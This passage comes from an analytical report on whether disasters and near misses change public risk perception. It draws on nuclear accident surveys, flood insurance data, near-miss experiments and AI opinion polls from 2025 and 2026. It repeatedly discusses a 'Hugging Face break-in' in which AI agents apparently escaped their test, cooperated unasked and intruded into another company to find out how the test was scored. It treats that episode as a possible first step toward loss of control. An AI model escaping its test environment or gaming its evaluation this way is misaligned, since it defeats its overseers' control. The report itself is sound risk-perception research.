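| Perceived risk | 2.82 | 4.62 | +1.80 |
| Perceived benefit | 3.27 | 2.50 | −0.77 |
| Acceptance of nuclear power | 3.34 | 2.65 | −0.69 |
| Trust in government and nuclear companies | 3.15 | 2.81 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of nuclear risks | 2.52 | 2.85 | +0.33 |

Perceived risk rose more than two and a half times as much as acceptance fell. Most of the evidence on nuclear accidents comes from polls about support, which may therefore understate how much more dangerous people think a technology has become. People also thought nuclear power was less beneficial, although the Tianwan plant was producing electricity as before.

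Personal relevance made a large difference. The share of opponents rose by only 6 to 11 points on three questions about nuclear power in China generally, and many supporters became neutral. It rose by 41 points on a question about building a nuclear plant in the respondent's own city. People living within 10 kilometres of the plant had been the most accepting before the accident. Huang and colleagues suggest that these residents may have been used to the plant or preferred to believe it was safe, or that more worried people had already moved away. Their acceptance fell the most after the accident, even though it happened in another country.

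The two surveys were more than two and a half years apart and covered different people, so some of the increase could have come from a trend that began before the accident. But the second survey began less than three weeks after the accident, and 1.80 points is a very large increase on a five-point scale, so Fukushima is by far the most likely cause of most of the increase.

A follow-up in the same area, *The changing risk perception towards nuclear power in China after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (2018), found that three years after the accident perceived risk had partly fallen back, and acceptance, perceived benefit and trust had partly recovered. Acceptance recovered most in the groups where it had dropped most. But people were still more opposed to a plant in their own city than they had been before Fukushima, and still much less tolerant of moderately serious incidents. In 2011,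 half of the respondents would accept a level 3 event on the seven-level international severity scale no more than once in 150 years.

### Why countries reacted differently

Researchers have found it hard to explain why support for nuclear power fell more in some countries than in others. In 2013 Younghwan Kim and two colleagues analysed the same international poll as Latré and colleagues, and concluded that support fell more in countries further from Fukushima. Latré and colleagues used a model that allowed for similarities between people in the same country, and found that support fell more in countries closer to Fukushima. That result disappeared when they left out China, Hong Kong, South Korea and Vietnam. They also found larger falls in countries that were building new reactors, but this depended on China and Russia. Press freedom and a country's reliance on nuclear power made no clear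 difference.

The same national characteristics predicted how much people supported nuclear power much better than they predicted how that support changed after the accident. Countries that produced nuclear energy had more supporters both before and after the accident, but did not lose noticeably more or fewer supporters than other countries.

Bauer and colleagues looked for an explanation in cultural memory, their term for the images and past reactions that a society draws on when something new happens. They found that countries where acceptance fell most after Chernobyl also tended to see the largest falls after Fukushima (a correlation of 0.84, where the maximum is 1). Memory of Three Mile Island seems to have faded, since reactions to it did not predict reactions to Fukushima.

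That correlation rests on only 11 countries, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.48 to 0.96. Italy had the largest fall after both accidents, and with so few countries one such case can raise a correlation considerably. The cause may also be something other than memory. A country with a strong anti-nuclear movement might react sharply to every accident because the movement is still campaigning, even if few people remember the last one. Bauer and colleagues also tested whether a recent rise in support had softened the reaction to Fukushima, but the result changed direction depending on which countries they included.

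National news coverage probably contributed. Latré and colleagues cite research showing that journalists in Germany and Belgium wrote a good deal about what Fukushima meant for their own countries, and that British journalists wrote less about what it meant for Britain. In Finland, according to Bauer and colleagues, people could clearly distinguish Finnish technology from Japanese, so they took the accident as evidence about Japan's reactors and not their own.

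### How prior attitudes shaped the lesson

The Swiss research is the most useful for warning shots because it followed the same people over time. Siegrist and Visschers (2013), in *Acceptance of nuclear power*, posted questionnaires to people in German-speaking Switzerland in autumn 2010, immediately after the accident in March 2011, and again that October. All three were answered by 463 people. Acceptance of nuclear power fell, but the average change was moderate, and people's answers were highly correlated across the three surveys. Their attitudes before the accident also strongly influenced how they judged future scenarios with different shares of nuclear power. Siegrist and Visschers concluded that prior beliefs are important in how people interpret an accident.

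The correlations alone do not show this. A high correlation means that people stayed in roughly the same order from most to least supportive, which would also happen if everyone became equally more worried. For example, one person might be 20 per cent sure that nuclear power is too dangerous to use, and another 60 per cent sure. If both think an accident is twice as likely when that view is true, Bayes' theorem raises their estimates to about 33 and 75 per cent after an accident, so they still disagree even though they learned the same thing from it.

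Prior attitudes distort what people learn from the accident only if people also disagree about how much it reveals. A supporter might blame a freak tsunami, while an opponent might take the accident as proof that engineers never foresee everything. To detect this disagreement, a survey would need to ask people what caused the accident and whether something similar could happen in Switzerland, as well as whether they support nuclear power.

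Trust is a likely reason for such differences. Visschers and Siegrist (2013), in *How a Nuclear Power Plant Accident Influences Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, surveyed 790 Swiss people five months before the accident and directly after it. Both times, trust greatly affected how risky and how beneficial people thought nuclear power was, which in turn affected whether they accepted it. Someone who trusts their local operators can hear about a disaster elsewhere and assume that the local operators are more careful.

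*Why have some people changed their attitudes toward nuclear power after the accident in Fukushima?* (Siegrist, Sütterlin and Keller, 2014) compared telephone interviews from about 15 months before the accident and 20 months after it to study former supporters who had become opponents or undecided. Their change of attitude was more than a few weeks of alarm. Swiss media coverage had become more balanced by the time of the second interviews. *Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima* reports that less than a year after the accident, coverage of nuclear energy's benefits had returned to about its earlier level, though coverage of its drawbacks stayed high.

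This evidence partly supports Elmore's claim that a warning shot mostly works on people who are already prepared to see it as one, but not the stronger claim that nobody else changes their mind. The residents closest to the Tianwan plant were at first the most willing to live near it, and their views changed the most. By 2011, the Swiss had been arguing about nuclear power for decades, whereas many people have hardly considered whether AI could cause extinction. Views on AI risk may therefore be easier to change, and an early change may also be easier to reverse.

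### How far the comparison with AI holds

NickGabs draws seven lessons from Three Mile Island: accidents can change public opinion quickly; an accident's size has little to do with whether it changes opinion; fiction and news coverage matter; people react more strongly when they distrust those in charge; people can fear something they don't understand; campaigners need allies; and laws on a complicated technology may not work well. NickGabs predicts a substantial chance that an AI warning shot would make the public concerned, partly because many people already distrust large technology companies.

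NickGabs acknowledges that the essay's single case is weak evidence. The essay also uses Three Mile Island because the public reacted to it, and a case chosen that way can show that a strong reaction is possible but not how often one happens. The comparison should include the earlier American accidents that drew little attention, which are evidence against expecting a strong reaction.

Nuclear accidents have resembled the feared disaster much more closely than AI incidents have. A partial meltdown is an early stage of a full one, so at Three Mile Island people had to imagine only a little more of what was already happening. Chernobyl and Fukushima were the disaster itself, and are the only two accidents at the top level of the international scale. The Hugging Face break-in resembles the beginning of a loss of control, because agents left their test and cooperated in ways nobody had asked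 for. But many more steps separate it from human extinction, and people can doubt each of them. The large falls in support for nuclear power after 1986 and 2011 are therefore a poor guide to how a small AI incident would affect belief in extinction. The fall after Three Mile Island is a better guide, though probably still an overestimate.

People also already shared an image of nuclear catastrophe from Hiroshima, which Trippenbach and colleagues think helped "The Day After" succeed. The image seems to have affected opinion about power plants too. In a *New York Times* poll that NickGabs cites, 36 per cent of respondents believed that the accident at Three Mile Island would produce a mushroom cloud. A power reactor cannot explode like an atomic bomb, and confusing the two made the accident more frightening to these people than an accurate understanding would have.

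The nearest equivalent for AI is the machine uprising in films such as *Terminator*. Trippenbach and colleagues think these films give people a reference point but make an AI takeover seem to belong with superhero villains. NickGabs is more hopeful about fiction, because journalists covering Three Mile Island kept comparing it to *The China Syndrome*. That film, however, was about an ordinary American power plant and a dishonest company, and a similar accident happened within days of its release. A film about killer robots has much less in common with a break-in at a website for developers. There has also been no real AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima, so people can recognise the image of a machine uprising immediately and still regard it as fiction.

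Daily use is the hardest difference between nuclear power and AI to assess. Electricity from a nuclear plant is the same as any other, so people in 1979 could turn against nuclear power without giving up anything they noticed. People who use a chatbot every day know what they would lose, so they may be less willing to decide that AI is too dangerous. Familiarity may also reassure them. But the people most used to living beside the Tianwan plant lost confidence fastest, perhaps because they could most easily imagine an accident there.

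If daily use made people react that way to AI, they would probably worry first about the product they use. A person living near a reactor fears the kind of accident that happened at Fukushima. For a parent whose child uses a chatbot, the Raine case is a closer parallel than the Hugging Face break-in, and the parent can respond by taking the chatbot away without forming any view about extinction.

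## Whether small disasters and near misses raise concern about larger ones

Nuclear accidents are too rare to show in much detail how long concern lasts, or how people react when a disaster is narrowly avoided. Floods and hurricanes are common enough for researchers to compare thousands of communities. Responding to them also costs money, so people's responses are better evidence of concern than survey answers. But most of this research is about whether people who have been through one flood or storm prepare for another of the same kind, while spillover would require them to start expecting something much worse.

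### How long concern lasts after a flood

American home insurance does not cover flood damage, so homeowners decide each year whether to buy separate flood insurance. The federal government sets the price, which hardly changes after a flood, so a jump in purchases most likely means homeowners think another flood has become more probable. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2013) used these purchases to study the effects of 643 floods between 1990 and 2007, all serious enough for the president to declare a disaster.

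In communities damaged by a flood, the number of flood insurance policies per person rose by 8 per cent in the year of the flood. The increase peaked at 9 per cent a year later and then shrank, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish it from zero. The same rise and decline followed when a community flooded again. These are relative changes, so a town of 1,000 households that started with 100 policies would gain about nine, and nearly 900 households would still have no flood insurance.

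Most American communities have decades of flood records, so homeowners should not learn much from one more flood. Suppose a town flooded in 5 of the past 50 years, and its residents estimate the yearly chance of a flood by dividing floods by years. After another flood, their estimate would rise from 10 per cent (5/50) to about 11.8 per cent (6/51), then return to 10 per cent after nine dry years (6/60). If they instead gave each year only 90 per cent of the weight of the year after it, they would in effect be using about ten years of records. Starting from the same 10 per cent, their estimate would rise to 19 per cent after the new flood and return to 10 per cent after about six dry years.

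Real homeowners behaved more like the forgetful homeowners in Gallagher's simulations. Simulated homeowners who used the whole flood record reacted too little at first and calmed down too slowly to match the insurance data. Real homeowners may forget earlier floods, or new residents may move in who know nothing about them. Purchases did fall back faster in growing communities, but counties with many newcomers did not differ significantly from those with few. The availability heuristic would also produce this rise and fall in purchases.

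The most relevant result for AI is that flood insurance purchases rose by about 3 per cent in communities that stayed dry but shared a local television market with a flooded one. This was a third of the increase in flooded communities, and it lasted for six years. Local stations in markets with a large flood ran more than three times as many stories about such floods as stations elsewhere. Within a television market, distance from the flood made no difference to purchases. Homeowners also reacted no more strongly when the flooded place had a flood history like their own.

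Nearly everyone who hears about an AI incident will learn of it secondhand, like the people in these dry communities. The result supports the warning-shot argument more than Pachur and colleagues' finding that deaths students remembered from the media had no detectable effect on their estimates. But people who react equally to relevant and irrelevant floods are probably responding to the amount of coverage, not to what the flood shows about their own risk. An AI incident that has little to do with loss of control could then cause as much concern as one that is highly relevant to it, if journalists covered both equally.

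Gallagher also found that expensive floods had no more effect than cheap ones. Homeowners seem to have concluded that floods were more likely, but not that they could be worse. If people learn from AI incidents in the same way, they might expect more break-ins but still not expect a catastrophe. This evidence is limited, though, because Gallagher counted policies and not the amount of cover, so he would have missed any insured homeowners who bought more cover because they feared a worse flood.

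### How people interpret a narrow escape

A near miss is an event that could have been a disaster but was not, usually because of luck. A hurricane may weaken just before it reaches a city, or a few trees may happen to shield a house from a mudslide. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin argued in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (2011) that information about near misses can make people wrongly think a hazard is less risky.

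Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* summarises a paper reporting two studies based on hypothetical scenarios. In the first, participants decided how much flood insurance to buy, and some of them had narrowly escaped flood damage before. In the second, they decided whether to evacuate ahead of a possible hurricane. Participants who had experienced a near miss bought less insurance, sometimes none, and were less willing to evacuate, even though the information they had indicated a high risk. Experts in risk analysis and natural disasters reacted the same way as members of the public.

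A near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they see it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) tested this in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, using decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur made riskier choices afterwards, while seeing it as a disaster that almost happened encouraged people to take precautions. Robin Dillon calls the first kind "resilient" and the second "vulnerable". For example, a homeowner might learn that the last three storms left the house undamaged, which is a resilient near miss. Or they might learn that one of those storms dropped a tree where their car usually stands, which is a vulnerable one because it draws attention to luck.

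It is less clear what changes in people's minds. Dillon's *Close encounters*, an article for disaster planners, attributes the effect to how dangerous the event feels rather than to a new judgement of how likely it is. A later experiment by members of the same team found that people who heard about a near miss with no visible damage became more optimistic, which partly explained why they took fewer precautions. But in the 2011 press release, Dillon suggested that people come to see the good outcome as more certain, which sounds like a judgement about likelihood.

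The evidence that near misses reassure people is weaker than Sandman, who writes about risk communication, claims. He calls the research "unequivocal" that people find near misses reassuring much more often than alarming. In 1996, many South Carolina residents evacuated before Hurricane Bertha, which missed the state, and Hurricane Fran threatened it soon afterwards. Dillon cites a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter which found that the false alarm had only a minor influence on whether people left for Fran. People also differ in how they tend to interpret near misses. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-item questionnaire, developed with 298 respondents, that measures this tendency and predicted their reactions to a disaster scenario.

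### When a near miss should be reassuring

It can be reasonable to find a near miss reassuring. Suppose someone thinks a laboratory's safeguards are equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong safeguards stop 99 per cent of dangerous events from becoming disasters, and weak ones stop half. If the person learns only that a dangerous event ended without disaster, then by Bayes' theorem the probability that the safeguards are strong rises from 50 to about 66 per cent.

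But the fact that the event started is also evidence about the safeguards. Suppose a dangerous event starts in 5 per cent of years with strong safeguards and in 50 per cent of years with weak ones. The chance that an event starts and ends harmlessly in a given year is then about 5 per cent if the safeguards are strong (0.05 × 0.99) and 25 per cent if they are weak (0.5 × 0.5). Someone who considers how often such events start, as well as how this one ended, should go from 50 per cent confidence in the safeguards to about 17 per cent, despite having the same information about the outcome as someone who considers only the ending.

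An AI system that escapes from a test has overcome a barrier meant to stop it, so the escape is evidence about the barrier even if no harm follows. A hurricane forms whether or not a house is sturdy, so neither its approach nor a lucky change of direction is evidence about the house. A near miss like the AI escape therefore gives people more reason for alarm than the ones in the hurricane experiments, whether or not they notice it.

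### Small losses, large losses and near misses in a simulated world

Liang, Rakow and colleagues (2022), in *The day after the disaster*, combined seven experiments in which 841 students chose where to live in a computer-generated world. In each of 400 rounds, a student picked a house in one of three villages and earned points that affected a small cash bonus. Houses in the two risky villages earned more points in an ordinary round, but a disaster could wipe out many rounds' earnings. The students could see the exact risks throughout.

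| | Safe village | Rare, large disasters | Frequent, small disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a disaster per round | 0 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| Average share of houses damaged | None | 90% | 9% |
| Risk to any one house per round | 0 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Average points per round, moderate damage | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Average points per round, severe damage | 10 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Share of choices, moderate damage | 41% | 30% | 29% |
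| Share of choices, severe damage | 52% | 23% | 25% |

The two risky villages were equally dangerous for anyone living there, but students were more inclined to move away after a rare, large disaster than after a small one. Losing points themselves had a much stronger effect than a near miss, in which a disaster damaged other houses in the village but not their own. When the damage was severe, the safe village was clearly the better choice, yet students still chose the risky villages nearly half the time. A minority kept going back, despite having all the information and experience they needed to avoid the risky villages.

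In this world, near misses made students slightly more cautious, probably because they could see blackened squares where their neighbours' houses had been. Someone whose city a hurricane bypasses may see no damage at all. The public's position after the Hugging Face break-in was somewhere between the two, because another company had suffered a real intrusion but there was little to see.

This evidence suggests that a hundred small AI failures would change behaviour less than one failure that did the same total harm, which is a problem for people who expect a steady run of minor incidents to convince the public. The comparison with AI is rough, because the students were playing for a bonus of about $2.50 and already knew the odds. In a separate hurricane simulation, people's spending on protection depended mainly on the losses they had suffered, not on the losses protection had spared them.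 Successful AI safety measures may likewise do little to motivate further protection, since people cannot easily count the disasters those measures prevented.

### Concern about one storm and concern about the next

In late August 2019, forecasters expected Hurricane Dorian, which reached Category 5, to strike Florida, but it never made landfall there. For *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2023) interviewed 871 people in flood-prone areas as the storm approached, and questioned 255 of them again several months later. Their average worry about flooding had fallen from 2.6 to 2.4. Their concern about the consequences and their estimates of the yearly chance of a flood and the damage it would cause had not changed significantly.

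This is the only one of these studies that followed people through a real near miss, and the effect was small. It does not clearly show false reassurance, because the first interviews took place during the emergency, when worry was probably unusually high. The later answers may only reflect a return to normal. Testing whether Dorian left people less worried than before would have required a survey from before the storm formed. Only 12 per cent of the people first contacted took part, and the sample was older and better educated than the coastal population.

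About 65 per cent of respondents interviewed during the storm were worried that Dorian would damage their home or belongings, but only 36 per cent were worried about flooding at their home in general. If concern does not easily extend from a particular hurricane to floods in general, it seems less likely to extend from a particular break-in to human extinction. People can also believe that a risk exists without feeling concerned about it. Four in five respondents put the yearly chance of a flood at their home at 1 in 100 or higher, yet more than half said the chance was too low to concern them.

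Longer studies of the same region had similar results. *A longitudinal investigation of risk perceptions and adaptation behavior* followed residents of Florida and Texas for five years and found that, on average, they did not think the future risk from tropical cyclones was increasing. They mostly thought about cyclones in terms of recent storms or ones they expected soon. Their sense of personal risk was unrelated to their view of future risk.

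Bad experiences can still make people more worried about the same hazard. Stanford University's *Personal experience and disaster adaptation* describes surveys in Florida, Texas and California in which people who had suffered in hurricanes or wildfires saw a higher risk from those hazards, reported doing more to protect themselves, and supported public measures more. These are correlations, and the higher perceived risk concerned specific hazards.

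Being close to a disaster does not always make people more concerned. *Progression of the "Psychological Typhoon Eye" and Variations Since the Wenchuan Earthquake* found in three surveys over a year that people in the areas most devastated by China's 2008 earthquake reported less concern about safety and health than people in less damaged areas. Respondents who were closer to victims were also less concerned. One suggested reason is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. People who have to go on living somewhere dangerous can reduce that discomfort by deciding that the place is safe. People who depend on AI at work might do the same, and so be among the least worried after an incident even though it affected them most.

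### What people think caused the disaster

Climate change is a better test of spillover, because people can see a flood or fire as a sign of a much larger danger. In *How will climate change shape climate opinion?* (2019), Peter Howe and three colleagues reviewed 73 papers on whether experiencing unusual weather affects people's views on climate change. They found mixed evidence, with some support for a weak effect. The papers were hard to compare because they measured weather and opinion in so many different ways.

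Chad Hazlett and Matto Mildenberger studied votes instead of survey answers in *Wildfire Exposure Increases Pro-Environment Voting within Democratic but Not Republican Areas* (2020). In Californian neighbourhoods within 5 kilometres of a recent wildfire, the fire raised support for environmental ballot measures by 5 to 6 percentage points. The effect weakened with distance and was concentrated in Democratic areas, with almost no effect in strongly Republican ones. A fire near people's homes is a concrete and personally relevant warning, but it barely changed votes in places where most people doubted the larger danger or opposed the remedy.

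*Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world* (Viktoria Cologna and colleagues, 2025) covers about 72,000 people in 68 countries. People who believed that climate change had made extreme weather worse were more likely to support climate policies, while living in a place with more of such weather mostly did not predict support. This fits the idea that an event matters less than what people believe caused it. But the correlation cannot show that teaching people to make the connection would increase support, because people who already want climate policies may be more inclined to blame climate change for a flood.

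People could blame the Hugging Face break-in on one company's poor security or on the difficulty of controlling capable AI systems. The second explanation is the equivalent of blaming a disaster on climate change. The Californian votes suggest that people might choose between the two out of party loyalty if politicians came to disagree about AI as they do about climate change.

### COVID-19 as a warning about worse pandemics

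COVID-19 is the closest parallel to a severe AI warning shot. The researchers who drew up the eight conditions for a successful warning shot put its toll at between 15 and 35 million extra deaths. Even so, it was far milder than the worst pandemic that specialists fear, which could involve a deliberately engineered virus. The researchers argue that societies have since done surprisingly little to prevent another pandemic, despite options such as stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring wastewater, cleaning the air in buildings and planning vaccine distribution in advance.

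Schoonover (2025), in *Updating Mental Models of Risk*, describes the same pattern more generally. A pandemic emerges, scientists develop vaccines and life returns to normal. Schoonover blames an outdated habit of treating disasters as separate events. For example, the US flood insurance programme still relies on maps of past floods, which underestimate future risk as the climate changes. Governments could make a similar mistake with AI by writing rules that would have prevented the last incident, such as stricter isolation of test machines, but don't address systems with new abilities.

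Governments have taken some action on pandemics. In May 2025 the member states of the World Health Organization adopted an agreement on preventing and preparing for them. In the same month President Trump ordered new restrictions on federal funding for research that could make viruses more dangerous. Soares had criticised governments for failing to ban this kind of research after COVID-19. Both measures took five years and leave much undone, so "little prevention" still seems a fair description for a disaster of this size. But they count against the stronger claim that a severe warning has no effect on policy.

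This record is also weaker evidence about public belief than writers on AI sometimes assume. People may have become much more afraid of future pandemics while governments ignored them, or while they grew too tired of the subject to demand anything. Spillover would mean more people expecting a pandemic much deadlier than COVID-19, so a survey would have to ask about that specifically. A general question about infectious disease wouldn't measure it, because in 2020 most people would have been thinking of COVID-19 itself.

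There are reasons to expect only a modest rise in concern. People who lived through COVID-19 may judge how bad a pandemic can get by that one, just as the managers in Kates's study of flood plains judged floods by recent ones. What they learn about engineered viruses also depends on where they think the virus came from. They learn little about the danger from laboratories if they believe it passed to humans from an animal, and much more if they believe it escaped from a lab. Scientists have not resolved the question, so people can reasonably see the same disaster as a warning about different things.

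### The Hugging Face break-in as a near miss

The Hugging Face case supports both of Dillon's interpretations. It can be seen as a sign of resilience because both companies caught the agents and nobody was hurt. It can also be seen as a sign of vulnerability, because OpenAI did not notice until three days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion, and it was luck that the agents' goal was nothing more harmful than finding out how a test was scored.

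When a hurricane turns away from Florida, everybody knows what disaster was avoided, but people disagree about whether the Hugging Face incident came anywhere near a catastrophe. Someone who thinks AI could take over may see it as the first half of a takeover, while someone who has never considered this will probably see a break-in that happened and ended, and will have no reason to ask whether luck or good engineering prevented something worse. The vulnerable reading may therefore occur mainly to people who already believe in the larger danger.

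Concern about AI may well fade quickly after an incident, as it does after floods, but that would be less of a mistake. Gallagher assumed that each community's flood risk stayed constant, so a flood from 20 years ago was as informative as a recent one. AI systems change from month to month, so it is partly reasonable to give less weight to what an old model did. That change also makes a period without incidents a poor reason for reassurance, since the systems in use at the end are not the ones that behaved well at the beginning.

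Homeowners could also act on their fear by buying flood insurance, which protects the buyer whatever the neighbours do. Even so, the increase in purchases was small and temporary. Nobody can buy protection against an AI catastrophe for their own household. People who worry about one have to act through politics or conversation, where one person's effort makes little visible difference, and they may find it easier to stop worrying.

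## Opinion polls before and after the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026

Nobody can buy insurance against an AI catastrophe, so opinion polls are the main evidence on whether recent AI incidents changed what people believe. Few of the many polls repeat a question in the same words, and Our World in Data notes that most surveys of attitudes to AI are snapshots. It names two recurring YouGov surveys among the few exceptions, but one is about losing jobs to automation and the other is about whether robots will surpass human intelligence.

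### Concern before the Hugging Face break-in

In November 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that concern about loss of control had held steady at around 60 per cent. The polls they cited included a British government survey from 2023 and Seismic's own survey from June 2025, which covered about 2,000 people in each of five countries. This is weak evidence that concern had not changed, because differences between the two surveys could hide a real rise or fall.

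Fewer people were worried about extinction. YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race. MarketingProfs reports that 36 per cent were very or somewhat concerned in a poll of 1,110 adults that ended on 3 December 2024. In March 2025 YouGov found 37 per cent, including 14 per cent who were very concerned. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 60 per cent, but they suggest that many people already worried about losing control of AI without worrying about extinction. For them, the Hugging Face break-in would confirm an existing fear, but spillover to worry about extinction would still require a further step.

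YouGov found that concern about extinction rose between March and mid-2025. This was before the Raine family sued OpenAI and about a year before the break-in, so at least part of any increase between early 2025 and late 2026 has another cause.

Online searches changed more visibly after an incident. In data from Trippenbach and colleagues, searches for "AI regulation" rose after the suicide stories of August 2025, with no comparable rise after three well-publicised events of 2023: an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, a statement by experts on the risk of extinction, and an international summit at Bletchley Park. This suggests that an incident can get people's attention when expert warnings do not. But people search for regulation for many reasons, including news about legislation, and a search shows interest in a subject, which is closer to salience than to belief. People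 frightened by the experts' statement might also have searched for phrases other than the two the researchers tracked.

General unease about AI was already high by the summer of 2026. Pew Research Center (2026) finished a survey of 3,488 American adults on 28 June, 18 days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion. It found that 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 50 per cent a year earlier. That difference could be due to sampling. The figure was 37 per cent in 2021 (SSRS, 2026), so nearly all of the increase had happened by June 2025. Concern was still rising among young adults (Pew Research Center, *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb*, 2026), and jobs are one likely reason. Gallup (2026) found that the share of people aged 18 to 29 who expect AI to increase the number of US jobs fell from 14 to 5 per cent in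 a year.

Two other poll series suggest the same. YouGov (2026) found in a poll ending on 2 April that 46 per cent of Americans expected AI to have negative effects on society, up from 40 per cent in March 2025. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 42 per cent of those interviewed in February and March expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years, compared with 39 per cent in June and July. The second round ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible for the break-in.

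Two polls about extinction were under way at the start of June. YouGov (2026) found that 22 per cent of Americans agreed with a claim that AI is an existential threat and 50 per cent disagreed. In the other poll, of 3,008 registered voters, 27 per cent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, points out that only 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and that 25 per cent thought extinction likely without naming it. So only about 2 per cent both thought extinction likely and named AI as a top issue. They made up perhaps a third of the voters who named AI, and the rest presumably named it for other reasons.

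### The polls of September 2026

Several pollsters returned to the subject in September. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61 per cent of American liberals were concerned about AI ending humanity, up from 42 per cent in 2023, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports on a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, in which 39 per cent thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 per cent in August. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March.

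The table groups the repeated questions by subject and by whether pollsters asked them before or after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July 2026. A dash means the series has no result listed for that period.

| Subject | Question | Before the disclosure | After the disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | YouGov: concerned that AI will end the human race | 2023: liberals 42%, conservatives 45%. December 2024: all adults 36%. March 2025: all adults 37% | September 2026: liberals 61%, conservatives 44% |
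| General | Pew: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 2021: 37%. June 2025: 50%. June 2026: 52% | – |
| General | YouGov: effects on society will be negative | March 2025: 40%. April 2026: 46% | – |
| General | Annenberg: impact on the US will be negative | February–March 2026: 42%. June–July 2026: 39% | – |
| General | Reuters/Ipsos: AI is having a negative impact on society | – | August 2026: 36%. September 2026: 39% |
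| General | Quinnipiac: more harm than good in daily life | March 2026: little different from September | September 2026: 53% |

Only two of the six series have results from both periods. Quinnipiac's question is about everyday harm, and the answers barely changed. YouGov's is about extinction, but its comparison by ideology starts in 2023. If the 19-point rise over three years was steady, it was about half a point a month, and only about 1 point of it came in the two months after the break-in. There is no result by ideology from shortly before July to show how much of the increase came later.

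The choice of starting year also matters in the YouGov series. The overall figure for December 2024, 36 per cent, is lower than the 2023 figures for both liberals and conservatives, so concern had probably fallen in between. Conservatives may have become less worried after 2023 and more worried again by 2026, in which case comparing only the first and last polls would show no change.

Other September polls produced more striking figures. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. These add up to the 63 per cent in the headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Quinnipiac found that 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned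 that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

The questions asked in June and September were too different to show that belief in extinction had roughly tripled, from 22 or 27 per cent to 63 or 73. A person could have moved from the minority to the majority without changing their mind. Someone who thought all year that AI had a 5 per cent chance of destroying humanity might have disagreed in June that AI was an existential threat and told a pollster that extinction was unlikely. In September they could have described the same 5 per cent as a moderate risk and told Quinnipiac that they were somewhat concerned.

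Wording can greatly affect answers even to simpler questions. In early March 2026, a YouGov (2026) poll for the *Economist* found that 47 per cent expected AI's effects on society to be negative and 16 per cent positive. In the YouGov poll that ended on 2 April, the negative share was almost the same, but 31 per cent expected positive effects. The optimistic share is unlikely to have nearly doubled in less than a month, so the questions or the answer options probably explain most of the difference.

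Questions about extinction also need a time limit. A person who thinks AI will destroy humanity "one day" may mean in five years or in a thousand. Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 Americans in April of that year about the risk of extinction within 10 years and within 50. Repeating those questions would show whether people now think the danger is closer, which is one effect a warning shot is supposed to have.

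### Whether a three-point rise is real

The Reuters/Ipsos result is a useful example of how little a small change between two polls can show. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August poll had the same number, the standard error of the change, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is:

standard error = √(0.36 × 0.64 / 1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277) ≈ 0.019

The increase was 3 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.9 points and a 95 per cent confidence interval running from a fall of just under 1 point to a rise of nearly 7. If opinion had not changed, sampling alone would produce a difference at least this large about 12 per cent of the time. These figures treat the respondents as simple random samples. Ipsos, like other pollsters, weights its respondents to resemble the population, which usually makes the true error larger.

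The September figure was the highest since the series began in March, which makes a real increase a little more plausible. But the polls would need about 4,100 respondents each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true change of 3 points.

Sampling error is much less likely to explain the 19-point increase YouGov found among liberals. Even if each poll included only 300 liberals, the standard error of the change would be about 4 points.

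The Reuters/Ipsos comparison is also limited as evidence about warning shots because both polls came after the break-in. OpenAI had disclosed its part in July, so August respondents had already had a chance to react. If the rise from August to September is real, events in those weeks are a more likely cause than the original news.

### Expert warnings in the same weeks

There were many such events. In early September a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at Anthropic, put the chance of this at more than 10 per cent within a decade, according to the Straits Times. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI expressed support. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence. On 15 September he and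 Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, headlined a forum in Washington that called for stronger controls on AI.

Public First started its interviews the day after Amodei's essay and finished on the day of the forum. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent of respondents said they had followed the news of companies calling for a slowdown. News organisations and pollsters also connected the polls with the warnings. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) presented Public First's results as following warnings from industry figures. YouGov asked people in Britain on 10 September whether AI ending all human life was a realistic prospect, and its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* referred to a week of warnings about the technology.

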